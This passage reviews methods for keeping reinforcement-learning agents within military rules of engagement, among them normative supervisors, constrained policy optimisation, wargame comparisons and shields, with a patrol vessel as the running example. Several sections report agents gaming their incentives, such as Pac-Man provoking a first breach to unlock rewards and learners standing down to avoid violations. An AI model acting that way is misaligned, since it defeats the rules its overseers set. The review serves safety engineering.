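*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to proportionality. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with a score for every action in every state and adjusts a score after each reward. Each state in this model consists of a rating of low, medium or high for each of injuries, deaths and military advantage, and a yes or no for damage to civilian objects, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 states. The agent has two actions, which are to call the attack proportional or disproportional.

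In training, the program picked one of the 54 states at random and the agent classified it as proportional or disproportional. The agent gained 10 points if its answer matched an expert rule and lost 10 if it did not. After 1,000 rounds, it classified 20 states as disproportional and 34 as proportional, all in agreement with the rule. A second version counted psychological harm among the injuries and also reached 100% accuracy, with 22 states disproportional and 32 proportional.

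In both versions the test cases add up to 54, which is every state the agent had trained on. The result shows that Q-learning can memorise a table of rules, but a programmer could have got the same accuracy without any training by typing in the 54 answers. The agent added nothing to the expert rule, which had to exist before learning could begin.

This kind of agent also could not have worked out the answer for a state it had not trained on. Every score in the table starts at zero, and a reward for one state does not change the scores of the others in any useful way. If Maathuis had left ten states out of training, both answers would still have scored zero in those ten, and the agent could only have guessed. A neural network might do better, because it can apply patterns from one case to another. Maathuis leaves that to future work, along with noisy and incomplete information.

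Real cases are also harder because they are not labelled. Before the agent can answer, somebody has to decide whether the expected injuries are "medium" and the advantage is "high", a decision that requires most of the judgement. Two attacks that would kill very different numbers of civilians may both be labelled "high", and the agent must then treat them alike. Experts may also disagree about a case, and a single expert rule cannot represent their disagreement.

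The table has one modest use, which doesn't require a learning agent. Lawyers could look up which answers change when psychological harm is counted, and argue about them. Counting it raised the number of disproportional combinations from 20 to 22.

### Exceptions, conflicts and rules about breaches

Even when the facts are clear, rules can have exceptions, conflict with one another, or apply only after the agent has broken another rule. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) built a "normative supervisor" for such cases in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. It keeps the rules separate from the policy and expresses them in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. At each step it removes the actions that would break a rule, and the policy chooses the best of those left.

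They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes earn extra points by eating ghosts. A policy trained only for points ate an average of about 1.74 ghosts per game. The supervisor then imposed a rule against eating ghosts, with no retraining, and the average fell to 0.043 over 1,000 games. The policy still won 90.7% of its games, compared with 90.9% before. The logic took about a millisecond per decision on a laptop, so speed may not be an obstacle when the rules are this simple.

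Most of the remaining breaches occurred when edible ghosts had trapped Pac-Man in a corridor and every available move risked eating one. In such cases the supervisor picks the action that breaks the fewest rules. The patrol vessel always has a permitted action, because all three of its rules forbid force and holding satisfies them. A fourth rule requiring the agent to defend merchant ships would change this. If an unidentified craft attacked a merchant ship, holding would break the new rule and using force would break the identification rule.

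Counting breaches is a poor way to resolve such conflicts, because a late report counts the same as an unlawful killing. The logic allows designers to rank rules instead, and part of the ranking is already fixed, because international humanitarian law overrides rules of engagement. Commanders would have to rank the rest before the mission, or the programmers would in effect do it for them.

It is also easy to overlook rules for what an agent must do when it breaks another rule or cannot avoid breaking it. Neufeld and colleagues added one that required Pac-Man to stand still if it could not avoid eating a ghost, and in a recorded dilemma the supervisor recommended stopping. On the patrol vessel, a ban on unauthorised force does not cover what the agent must do after breaking it, so a similar rule might require the agent to report at once if it has used force without permission.

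Exceptions can create bad incentives for a learning agent. In one test, Pac-Man was free to eat any ghost for the rest of the game once it had broken the rule. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than twice as many as under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards influenced the learned policy so that it led Pac-Man into more situations where it could not avoid the first breach. If a force relaxed the patrol vessel's rules after a first exchange of fire, the vessel's agent might likewise learn to bring about that exchange.

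### When commanders change the rules

In the previous section's example, an area was closed while the patrol vessel was at sea, and its policy did not account for the closure. If the zone rule is in a separate list, the crew can add the new coordinates, and the check will apply them from the next decision. Neufeld and colleagues designed their supervisor partly to allow such updates. They point out that if the rules are built into the policy, every change requires retraining from scratch.

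The new rule takes effect at once, but the agent may perform much worse under it. In another Pac-Man test, the researchers added a rule against entering the squares with pellets that make ghosts edible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 90.7% to 13.9%. The policy had not been trained under this rule, so it kept favouring moves that the supervisor blocked. The move it ranked next was sometimes to stand still, which left Pac-Man in place until a ghost caught it. The rule also created new places where ghosts could trap it. The patrol vessel might similarly hold repeatedly in the closed area because its policy had not learned to warn other craft earlier.

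Retraining will not always help. A stricter version of the rule closed whole regions of the maze that contained pellets Pac-Man needed, so no policy could win while obeying it, and Pac-Man won no games. The Naval Postgraduate School's check for at least one successful route is designed to detect this kind of problem, so a crew could run that check before adopting an amended order.

Relaxing a rule carries a different risk. The supervisor had not changed how the Pac-Man policy ranked actions, so removing the ban would presumably have returned it to 1.74 ghosts per game. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore change the agent's behaviour immediately. An early version of Arkin's governor stored the law of war separately from mission rules and required two-key permission to change the law. The patrol vessel would need a similar safeguard, so that nobody could delete a legal prohibition as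 easily as an expired zone.

The alternative is to teach the rules through penalties, deducting points whenever the agent breaks one. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, did this with neural networks, again in Pac-Man. Without penalties, their agents ate between 3.6 and 3.8 ghosts per game. With penalties for eating ghosts, the average fell to 0.0089 with one learning method and 0.0048 with another. The agents learned to plan with the rule in mind instead of being blocked when they tried to break it. But even the lower average means about 48 breaches in 10,000 games, which would not satisfy a hard constraint.

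Small penalties may not deter the agent from breaking rules, but giving a rule absolute priority may lead it to neglect everything else. A patrol vessel, for example, might never leave harbour. Rewarding compliance instead of penalising breaches may lead the agent to prolong its task to collect more rewards.

To find suitable penalties, Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of rules and trained five policies in each trial. They report that the longest training took about five hours per policy on one processor core, so a full search at that length would take around 2,500 core-hours. Running many processors in parallel could shorten the wait, and a small amendment might not need a full search, but a commander who closes an area needs the agent to comply immediately.

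Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, write that an earlier version of the penalty method has the same weakness, because "norm updates require retraining". A summary of their work on AIhub adds that the earlier method did not guarantee that the best-scoring policy would break the rules the fewest times. They improve on it by treating each rule as a separate objective, which makes it easier to prioritise some rules over others.

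Engineers can combine the two approaches. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the normative supervisor during training to decide when to penalize the agent, and found the method effective whatever the size of the penalty. The patrol vessel's agent could learn its standing rules this way in port and keep the external check at sea. The check would then rarely need to intervene until a commander amended the rules. After that, the policy would keep proposing actions that the new rules forbid until it was retrained, and only the check would stop them.

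## Must a constraint hold on average or every time?

The Pac-Man agents trained with penalties rarely ate a forbidden ghost, which would satisfy a limit on the average number of breaches. The patrol vessel's three rules allow no breaches at all. Most methods for learning under constraints nevertheless enforce them only on average, partly because the average number of breaches has the same mathematical form as the average reward, so the same techniques can handle both.

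An average violation rate doesn't show where the breaches happen. Suppose that 95 of every 100 craft the vessel meets are in open water and five are in a crowded fishing ground. An agent that breaks a rule with every craft in the fishing ground and with none in open water has a violation rate of 5%. An agent that breaks a rule with one craft in twenty wherever it goes has the same rate, but it breaks the rules with far fewer of the craft in the fishing ground.

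### Four versions of a constraint

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost and a limit to the model of rewards. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it, the agent looks for the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\,:\,J_C(\pi)\le d}\ J_R(\pi),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

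Here *J_R* is the expected total reward, *J_C* is the expected total cost, and *d* is the limit on *J_C*. The cost *C* might be 1 at every step where the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, so the zone rule and the permission rule can be limited separately.

The discount factor γ suits rewards better than rules, because it gives later breaches less weight. With γ at 0.99, a breach at the hundredth step counts as only 0.37 of a breach, although unlawful force is just as unlawful late in a patrol as early on. When missions have a fixed length, designers can avoid this by setting γ to 1 for breaches.

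The formula also counts breaches, whereas a commander may care more about the chance that a mission contains any. The probability of at least one breach cannot exceed the expected number of breaches. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to connect some of the seven formulations it compares. If an agent averages at most 0.05 breaches per mission, at most 5% of its missions contain any. But an agent that breaks rules in only 2% of its missions can still exceed that average, because ten breaches in each of those missions come to 0.2 per mission overall.

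*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to construct such a cost and proves that meeting the resulting average limit is sufficient, but not necessary, to bound the probability of a violation. When costs are discounted, meeting the limit is only approximately sufficient unless the designers tighten it.

Four versions of a constraint matter for the patrol vessel:

| Constraint | What it requires |
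|---|---|
| Expected-cost | The violation rate, averaged over all situations, is at most *d* |
| Per-scenario | The violation rate is at most *d* in each scenario taken separately |
| Per-decision | Every action the policy might choose has a breach probability of at most *d* in the situation where it might choose it |
| Hard | The probability of any breach is zero |

For a mission with a single decision and the same *d* throughout, each of the stricter versions implies the looser ones:

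$$\text{hard}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{per-decision}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{per-scenario}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{expected-cost}$$

If no decision carries a breach risk above 5%, no average of those risks can exceed 5% either. None of the arrows can be reversed, and the fishing ground example shows this for the last one.

Even a per-decision constraint gives weak protection when a mission involves many decisions. If each of twenty independent encounters carries a 5% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 64%.

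The per-scenario version depends on how the designers define the scenarios. If they treat the whole strait as one scenario, violations in the fishing ground are again averaged with the agent's behavior elsewhere. If they make the fishing ground its own scenario, the agent from the example fails with a violation rate of 100%. The choice of scenarios is therefore part of the rule, and the officers who draft the rule should make that choice.

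### One 5% limit and three answers

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, illustrate the difference with a small example. A planner faces two equally likely contexts, A and B, and may break a limit in at most 5% of decisions. Three options exist in both contexts:

| Option | Expected reward | Violation rate in A | Violation rate in B |
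|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Deferring | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the 5% limit applies to the average, the best policy is the cautious plan in both contexts. Its violation rate is (0% + 10%) / 2 = 5% and its mean reward is 0.80. But all the violations happen in context B, where the rate is twice the limit.

If the 5% applies to every decision, the planner can't use the cautious plan in B and has to defer there. The mean reward falls to (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, and the planner defers half of all decisions.

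The per-scenario version, with each context as a scenario, gives an answer in between. In B the planner could choose at random, using the cautious plan half the time and deferring the other half. The violation rate in B is then exactly 5%, and the mean reward is 0.675. This is mathematically valid but a strange way to follow a rule. The planner still uses a plan with a 10% risk in half of the cases in B, and the rate is lower only because it defers at random in the rest. The principle of proportionality applies to each attack, so it would be hard to defend one on the grounds that the planner might have deferred instead.

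A hard constraint also gives a reward of 0.55 here, but only because the cautious plan never breaks a limit in A. If the plan broke one even once in a thousand times, a hard constraint would force the planner to defer everywhere, and the reward would fall to 0.30. This is why engineers are reluctant to impose hard constraints on outcomes they can't fully control. The zone and permission rules avoid this problem because a computer can check them in advance.

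### Putting a price on breaches

Neufeld and colleagues had to search for suitable penalties by running many trials. A Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, adjusts the penalty automatically while the agent learns. The agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where the multiplier λ is the price of a breach. The training program runs a batch of missions and measures the violation rate. It raises λ if the rate is above *d* and lowers λ if the rate is below. It then changes the policy to increase the reward minus the penalties at the new price, and runs the next batch.

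In the planner's example, when λ is 0, the agent prefers the risky plan in every context and breaks a limit in 60% of its missions. In context A, the cautious plan becomes better once λ exceeds 0.33, because giving up 0.2 in reward then saves more than 0.2 in penalties. In context B, it becomes better above 0.4. Between 0.4 and 5, the agent prefers the cautious plan in both contexts, which is the right choice for an average limit of 5%. Above 5, it defers in context B.

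So λ has to climb from 0 to 0.4 before the agent behaves acceptably, and it climbs only when the agent breaches the constraint. Designers can start λ higher, but if it starts too high, the agent may defer so much that it learns little about the other plans. Achiam and colleagues note that methods of this family can provably converge to a policy that satisfies the constraint. That guarantee covers the final policy, and the agent uses many others before reaching it.

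### Keeping each update close to the limit

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to control the intermediate policies as well. CPO changes the policy in small steps, each confined to a "trust region", the set of policies similar enough to the current one that data from the current policy still predict how they would behave. Within that region, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that step and only reduces the cost.

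The predictions can be wrong, because a new policy may reach situations that the old one rarely encountered. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the error:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The size of the trust region is δ, and ε measures how much the expected cost could change, in the worst state, if the agent followed the new policy instead of the old one for one step. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at only 0.001, the new policy could exceed the limit by up to 1.4 breaches per mission. This is a worst case, and CPO did enforce its constraints in the original experiments on simulated robots. But the formula does not guarantee that an agent will break no rules while it learns.

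The same paper derives a more cautious update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was. Its steps would be too small to be useful, so CPO approximates it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update. Even a perfect version would keep only the expected cost below *d*, so it would still allow some breaches unless *d* is zero.

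In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO or the standard Lagrangian methods, either during training or afterwards. Among the methods that learn by acting under an expected-cost constraint, they list a guarantee during training for only one, DOPE. Such guarantees are much more common for methods that impose a limit at every step.

### Aiming for zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no positive limit on expected cost makes sense when every breach is a catastrophe, so they set the limit to zero. Since a cost can't be negative, the average is zero only if the agent almost surely incurs no cost in any mission. The expected-cost constraint is then equivalent to the hard constraint, and the remaining problem is to find a learner that can satisfy it.

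Existing learners handle a violation limit of zero badly. Because the violation rate can't fall below zero, a Lagrangian method can raise its penalty weight λ but never lower it. The agent stays unsafe while λ is too small and overcautious once it is too large. CPO spends much of its time in its emergency mode, which ignores the reward.

Wagner and colleagues construct a simple case in which CPO never recovers from this. The agent first chooses whether to enter a state where it can earn a reward. Once there, it can take a safe action or one that may incur a cost. The best policy is to enter and act safely, but CPO never raises the probability of entering above its starting value, because staying out also reduces the cost.

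Their own method, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), is less strict at each step. It estimates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires a fixed fraction of it, 75% in the main experiments. The rest of the step can go towards raising the reward. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. The practical version works with estimates and has only a weaker guarantee of local improvement.

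They compared it with ten other learners on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals, push boxes or move quickly while respecting safety limits. Each learner trained for 20 million steps, with five random starts. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward, counting the reward as zero in any episode with a violation. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

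| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Lagrangian (PPO-Lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%; 7.5 | 99%; 0.96 | 86%; 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79%; 0.33 | 77%; −1.2 | 59%; −0.29 |
| Car Push | 71%; 0.38 | 93%; −1.3 | 65%; −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 68%; 1.6 | 86%; −1.3 | 47%; 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%; 1.4 | 82%; −0.73 | 45%; 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%; 860 | 100%; 880 | 58%; 510 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%; 48 | 99%; −3.8 | 57%; 18 |

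SB-TRPO offers the best compromise on most of these tasks, though CPO did slightly better on Hopper Velocity. On the harder ones, CPO was safer but useless. In videos of Car Goal, its robot avoids the area where the task takes place. The 66% is the most important figure for rules of engagement, because it means that a learner designed for zero violations still broke a limit in a third of its episodes on that task, even with 20 million steps of practice. Wagner and colleagues partly blame rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all such learners, and recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. An action filter would be one such safeguard.

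Safety Gymnasium users often allow a cost of 25 per episode. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the share of episodes without a violation under CPO fell from 99% to 54% on Car Circle, and from 99% to 0.1% on Swimmer Velocity. Reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 on Car Circle but barely rose on Swimmer Velocity. A learner that is allowed some violations is therefore likely to commit them, even when they add little reward.

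None of these figures measures safety during learning. SB-TRPO is meant for training in a simulator or another controlled setting, and safe exploration is outside its scope.

### Seven learners in a wargame

Bagci and colleagues carried out the most relevant comparison for military planning. Their system, CONCORD, proposes a complete air mission plan in a single decision, choosing from 8,640 options. Many of these amount to standing down, meaning the aircraft stay behind. The missions ran in the commercial wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations.

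A mission counted as a violation if more than a tenth of the crewed aircraft were lost, if a surviving one returned with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one entered closed airspace. The forces were so small that losing one crewed aircraft broke the first limit. Only the airspace limit is a rule of engagement, and it closely resembles the patrol vessel's zone rule. The other two protect the force's own aircraft and crews. Neither the reward nor the limits included civilians, and the learner received a list of targets, so the study has no counterpart to the identification rule.

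The team compared seven learners. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that only maximises the reward. Four were trained to keep the average violation rate at or below 5%: a Lagrangian version of PPO, that version with an airspace check, CPO, and a related method called FOCOPS. ASCPO limited a deliberately high estimate of the cost. The team's own learner, HardNet-PPO, was trained to keep the violation rate at or below 5% in every scenario.

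Each learner trained three times from different random seeds, with 8,000 simulated missions per run spread evenly over five scenarios. The team then tested each of the 21 resulting policies on 200 new variations of each scenario, using both the policy's top-ranked plan and plans sampled from the policy's probabilities. The sampled plans matter because a planning tool may offer alternatives, and because the expected-cost constraint applies to every plan the policy might produce.

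| Learner | Violations, best plan | Violations, sampled plans | Worst scenario in any run, best plan | Violations in training, by run | Mean reward, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 44.2% | 42.9% | 100% | 34.5–54.1% | 0.686 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 11.5–17.7% | 0.581 |
| The same with an airspace check | 6.8% | 7.9% | 76.5% | 9.8–14.2% | 0.570 |
| CPO | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.0% | 7.3–12.0% | 0.497 |
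| FOCOPS | 0.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.7–7.5% | 0.500 |
| ASCPO | 0.8% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 17.0–25.4% | 0.349 |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.0–4.2% | 0.574 |

The unconstrained learner broke a limit in 1,325 of 3,000 tests of its best plans. In 1,000 of those 1,325 tests, it entered closed airspace. Routes through that airspace scored slightly higher than the open routes it found, and the reward included no penalty for entering it.

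One of the CPO policies behaved like the planner's example. It broke a limit in 34 of its 1,000 tests, or 3.4%, which is well within the budget. All 34 violations happened in the same scenario, where the rate was 17%. One Lagrangian policy with the airspace check had a rate of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario. Another run of each learner stayed within 5% in every scenario, so the outcome depended on the random seed. An average limit lets a learner concentrate its violations in one scenario, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

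Before the policy chose a plan, the airspace check removed any whose main route crossed closed airspace. The Lagrangian learner with this check never entered closed airspace in 6,000 tests, while the version without it entered in 76 of 3,000 tests of sampled plans. For this kind of rule, checking the plan beforehand worked better than training the agent with penalties. The check did not help the learner stay within the other limits, and the learner lost more aircraft with it than without it.

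### How the certified set works

HardNet-PPO can choose only plans from a "certified set", because the policy gives every other plan a probability of zero. After every 200 missions, it retrains five models that predict how likely a plan is to break a limit in a given situation. A plan enters the set if it passes the airspace check and all five models predict a risk of 5% or less. Standing down is always in the set and is the only plan in it at the start.

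A learner that flew only certified plans would never find out which other plans are safe. HardNet-PPO therefore explores outside the set, but under a ration. In each scenario, it may explore only while

$$v<0.05\,(n+1),$$

where *n* is the number of missions flown in that scenario so far and *v* is the number with a violation. If the first mission breaks a limit, the learner has to fly 19 more from the certified set before it may explore again. Each violation thus closes exploration for about 20 missions, which holds the violation rate near 5% however poor the risk models are.

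For the last 2,000 missions, exploration stops and the program compares the predicted risks with what happens. In one scenario, 21 of 400 such missions broke a limit, slightly more than 5%. The program then lowered the highest acceptable predicted risk from 5% to 1.3%. In the tests that followed, the policy's best plan broke a limit in five of 200 missions, and its sampled plans did so in one of 200.

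"Certified" overstates the guarantee. The method always keeps the policy inside the set, but the set comes from learned predictions, so it can contain a plan that is riskier than predicted. A plan with a 4% risk also belongs in the set by design.

HardNet-PPO's measured violation rate still stayed within 5% in every scenario and run, for both kinds of test. In 27 of 30 tests, the rate was low enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%. HardNet-PPO was the only learner to keep its sampled plans within the limit everywhere, and it had the fewest violations in training.

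Its lead over the alternatives is narrower than this suggests. For the best plan alone, the Lagrangian learner and FOCOPS did slightly better, with 12 violations each in 3,000 tests against its 16. The Lagrangian learners were still raising their penalties when training ended, so a longer run might have helped them. ASCPO hardly learned, but Bagci and colleagues caution that this may be because of how they adapted it to single decisions. Every conclusion about a learner rests on three runs in one simulator.

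The tests were also fairly easy, because they only varied the layout of the five training scenarios and included no new ones. In 72 of the 105 combinations of policy and scenario, the policy recommended the same plan for all 200 variations. It had learned one plan for each scenario, often the same plan for several scenarios, and adapted little to the details of each situation.

### A clean record from doing nothing

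HardNet-PPO earned 0.574 on average, compared with 0.686 for the unconstrained learner. Almost all the difference came from missions it did not carry out. In ten of the 15 combinations of scenario and run, its plan went ahead and achieved something, and there it earned 0.690. The unconstrained learner earned 0.692 in the same ten cases, with 733 violations in 2,000 tests compared with HardNet-PPO's 16. Once the learner had found a good plan that obeyed the limits, obeying them reduced its earnings very little.

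In two of the five scenarios, the constrained learners usually failed to find a plan that was both effective and free of violations. Excluding ASCPO, five constrained learners ran three times in each of these scenarios, giving 30 results. In 23, the recommended plan did not go ahead with the mission. Only three results were effective and had no violations in all 200 tests. Good plans did exist in both scenarios, since the unconstrained learner found them in three of its six attempts.

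The training records show how HardNet-PPO missed them. In one scenario, two of its runs went ahead with only 58 and 64 of the 1,200 missions in which the ration applied, and broke a limit in 55 and 54 of those. These violations trained the learner to avoid going ahead, and the ration limited how many other plans it could try. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation, far more than either run had. The third run had the same ration but happened to try better plans early on. It then went ahead with 397 of its last 400 missions in that scenario without a violation.

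The unconstrained learner had an easier time because it was free to fail. Its violation rate peaked at around two thirds before it found its compliant plans in these scenarios. Bagci and colleagues suspect that early violations also pushed the other constrained learners towards standing down, but they have not tested this.

An evaluator can't tell from the violation record whether a learner stood down because no acceptable plan existed or because it failed to find one, since neither case adds a violation. The share of missions that go ahead can also mislead. In one run, HardNet-PPO recommended a plan that went ahead in all 200 tests and broke no limit, but achieved nothing. For each scenario, an evaluator therefore needs the violation rate, the share of missions that go ahead and the effect of those missions.

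Bagci and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards plans whose risk is still uncertain, or simulating more missions. Either is acceptable in a wargame, where all the learning in their study took place. HardNet-PPO broke a limit between 317 and 332 times per run, and nobody was hurt. At sea, the same allowance for violations would let the patrol vessel's agent break a rule in about one encounter in twenty in order to learn, and its commander has no authority to permit that. With an allowance of zero, the agent could use only actions it already considered safe, and if holding were the only one, it might keep holding throughout its service.

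## Can a filter guarantee that no rule is broken?

An action filter is another way to reach zero violations. The policy can learn and propose anything, but a separate component checks each proposed action and blocks forbidden ones before the vessel carries them out. Arkin's governor was an early example. CONCORD's certified set also restricted the learner's choices, but it relied on learned predictions of risk. If a filter checks exact rules instead, its designers can prove that the agent will never break them.

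The proof is short and correct, but it applies at sea only if its assumptions hold there. They are nearly true for the zone rule but far from true for the identification rule.

### Masks and shields

The simplest filter is a mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden in the present state. Suppose the policy gives holding a probability of 30%, warning 20%, asking 10% and force 40%, and the other craft is inside the protected zone. The mask sets the probability of force to zero, and the program scales the others up to 50%, 33% and 17%. The agent then cannot use force in the zone, however much reward it expects.

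A mask that checks only the present action can let the agent reach a position where no safe action remains. Pac-Man made only legal moves until ghosts had cornered it and every remaining move risked a breach. The patrol vessel's three rules can't trap it this way, because holding always satisfies them. But suppose a commander adds a rule that the agent must complete a warning to every approaching craft before the craft reaches the convoy. A warning takes two steps, and an unidentified craft comes one step closer each time.

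| Steps until the craft arrives | Warning so far | Actions that break no rule now | Actions a shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | Hold, warn, ask | Hold, warn, ask |
| 2 | None | Hold, warn, ask | Warn |
| 1 | Half complete | Hold, warn, ask | Hold, warn, ask |
| 1 | None | Hold, warn, ask | None |

When the craft is two steps away, holding is legal. One step later, it is too late to complete a warning, so the craft will reach the convoy unwarned at the next step, whatever the agent does. Force would not help, because it would immediately break the identification rule.

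A shield is a filter that avoids such traps by looking ahead. Software computes it by working backwards. It starts with a list of the states in which the agent has already broken a rule. It then adds every state in which each lawful action could lead to a state on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. In the example, the first pass adds the state in the last row. The second pass adds nothing, because a warning at two steps still works. The states that never make the list form the safe set *S*, and the shield allows

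$$\nabla(s)=\{\,a\in L(s)\ :\ \text{every state that can follow } s \text{ and } a \text{ is in } S\,\},$$

where *L(s)* contains the actions that break no rule in state *s*.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shielded policy as one that changes the agent's chosen action only if it is outside the allowed set. The program then substitutes an allowed action, such as the one with the highest learned score.

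Another advantage of a shield for a hard constraint is that it never interferes with a policy that already satisfies the constraint, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains. But it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a violation, which may rule out most of what the agent could usefully do.

Engineers therefore often use a looser shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the risk of a violation by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues show that this design cannot guarantee that the total risk stays within a limit, because several actions can each pass the check and together exceed that limit.

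They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on the probability of a violation without sometimes blocking a policy that obeys it. Suppose the patrol vessel is equally likely to be sent through a northern or a southern channel, each channel has a shortcut that always leads to a violation, and the limit is a 50% chance of a violation per voyage. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts meets the limit, but a policy that takes both always ends in a violation. When the vessel is in the northern channel, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the southern one. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

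A filter deals with one voyage at a time, while a limit on probability also covers possible voyages that did not happen. This is a practical reason to use hard constraints wherever they are feasible.

### Barrier functions and backup controllers

Listing every state works for a small example, but a ship's position and speed vary continuously. Control engineers use a barrier function for such cases, a formula *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

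$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1,$$

so *h* may shrink by at most the fraction η at each step. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is $\dot h(x)\ge-\eta\,h(x)$ with η > 0.

For example, let *h* be the patrol vessel's distance from an area it must not enter, and let η be 0.1 per minute. At 10 km, the vessel may come up to 1 km closer in the next minute, and at 1 km, up to 100 m closer. Since *h* never loses more than a tenth of its value in a minute, a vessel that starts outside the area stays outside. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calls this property forward invariance, meaning that every path that starts in the safe set stays there.

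If the agent's command would violate the inequality, the filter searches for the closest command that satisfies it. This suits a rudder or an engine, whose setting can be adjusted slightly, but not a decision between holding fire and using force, which has no intermediate options.

Even for steering, the inequality does not guarantee that a suitable command exists. Kushwaha and Biron list two unsolved problems with strict barrier filters. When there are several inequalities, there may be no command that satisfies them all. A filter may also block every move towards the goal, so that the system stops permanently. Stopping is safe, but a convoy escort that stops permanently has failed at its task.

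Run-time assurance uses a monitor to check whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe after the agent's next action. If not, the backup takes over. This avoids computing the whole safe set. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, built such a monitor for a simulated pendulum. The monitor simulated the agent's action, followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller. If the pendulum tilted too far at any point in the simulation, the backup acted instead.

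On the patrol vessel, the backup could be to warn the craft immediately and then hold. With the craft three steps away, the monitor simulates one step of holding followed by the backup, finds that the warning finishes in time, and lets the agent hold. At two steps the same simulation fails, so the backup starts the warning. The result matches the shield's, but the monitor has to examine only one possible future. However, it may intervene too early if a plan other than the backup would still have been safe.

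### The guarantee and its proof

All of these filters rest on the same theorem. Suppose that every action passes through the filter and that four assumptions hold:

1. The model is correct. Anything that can happen after an action is among the outcomes in the model.
2. The observation is correct. The state that reaches the filter is the true state.
3. The rules are complete. The filter checks every rule that binds the agent, with the meaning its drafters intended.
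4. A lawful fallback always exists. From the first step on, the filter has an available action that breaks no rule and leads only to states where such an action exists again.

Then the agent never breaks a rule.

The proof is by induction. The agent starts in the safe set. If it is in the safe set at step *t*, the filter passes the agent's own action if it is allowed and otherwise substitutes the fallback. Both actions are lawful and lead only to states in the safe set, so the agent is still in the safe set at step *t* + 1, and the same argument applies to every later step.

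None of the four assumptions concerns the policy, so the theorem holds even if the policy is badly trained or changes during a mission. This makes filters more promising for a learning agent than the penalties in the previous section, which guaranteed nothing until learning had finished. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the assumptions hold.

### A wrong model or a missing rule

In the warning example, the model assumes that a craft comes one step closer at a time. If a fast boat covers two, an agent that holds when the boat is three steps away ends up in the last row of the table, where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule. The shield would still approve holding, because it checks actions against the model, and the model underestimates the boat's speed.

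Designers can instead assume the worst case. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the risk of every action in small simulated worlds, including one where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible, so the agent doesn't have to learn to escape by trial and error. On the patrol vessel, a shield that assumed the fastest possible boat would start warning earlier and would warn many harmless craft. The theorem still doesn't apply if a craft first appears on radar one step away, because the vessel then begins outside the safe set.

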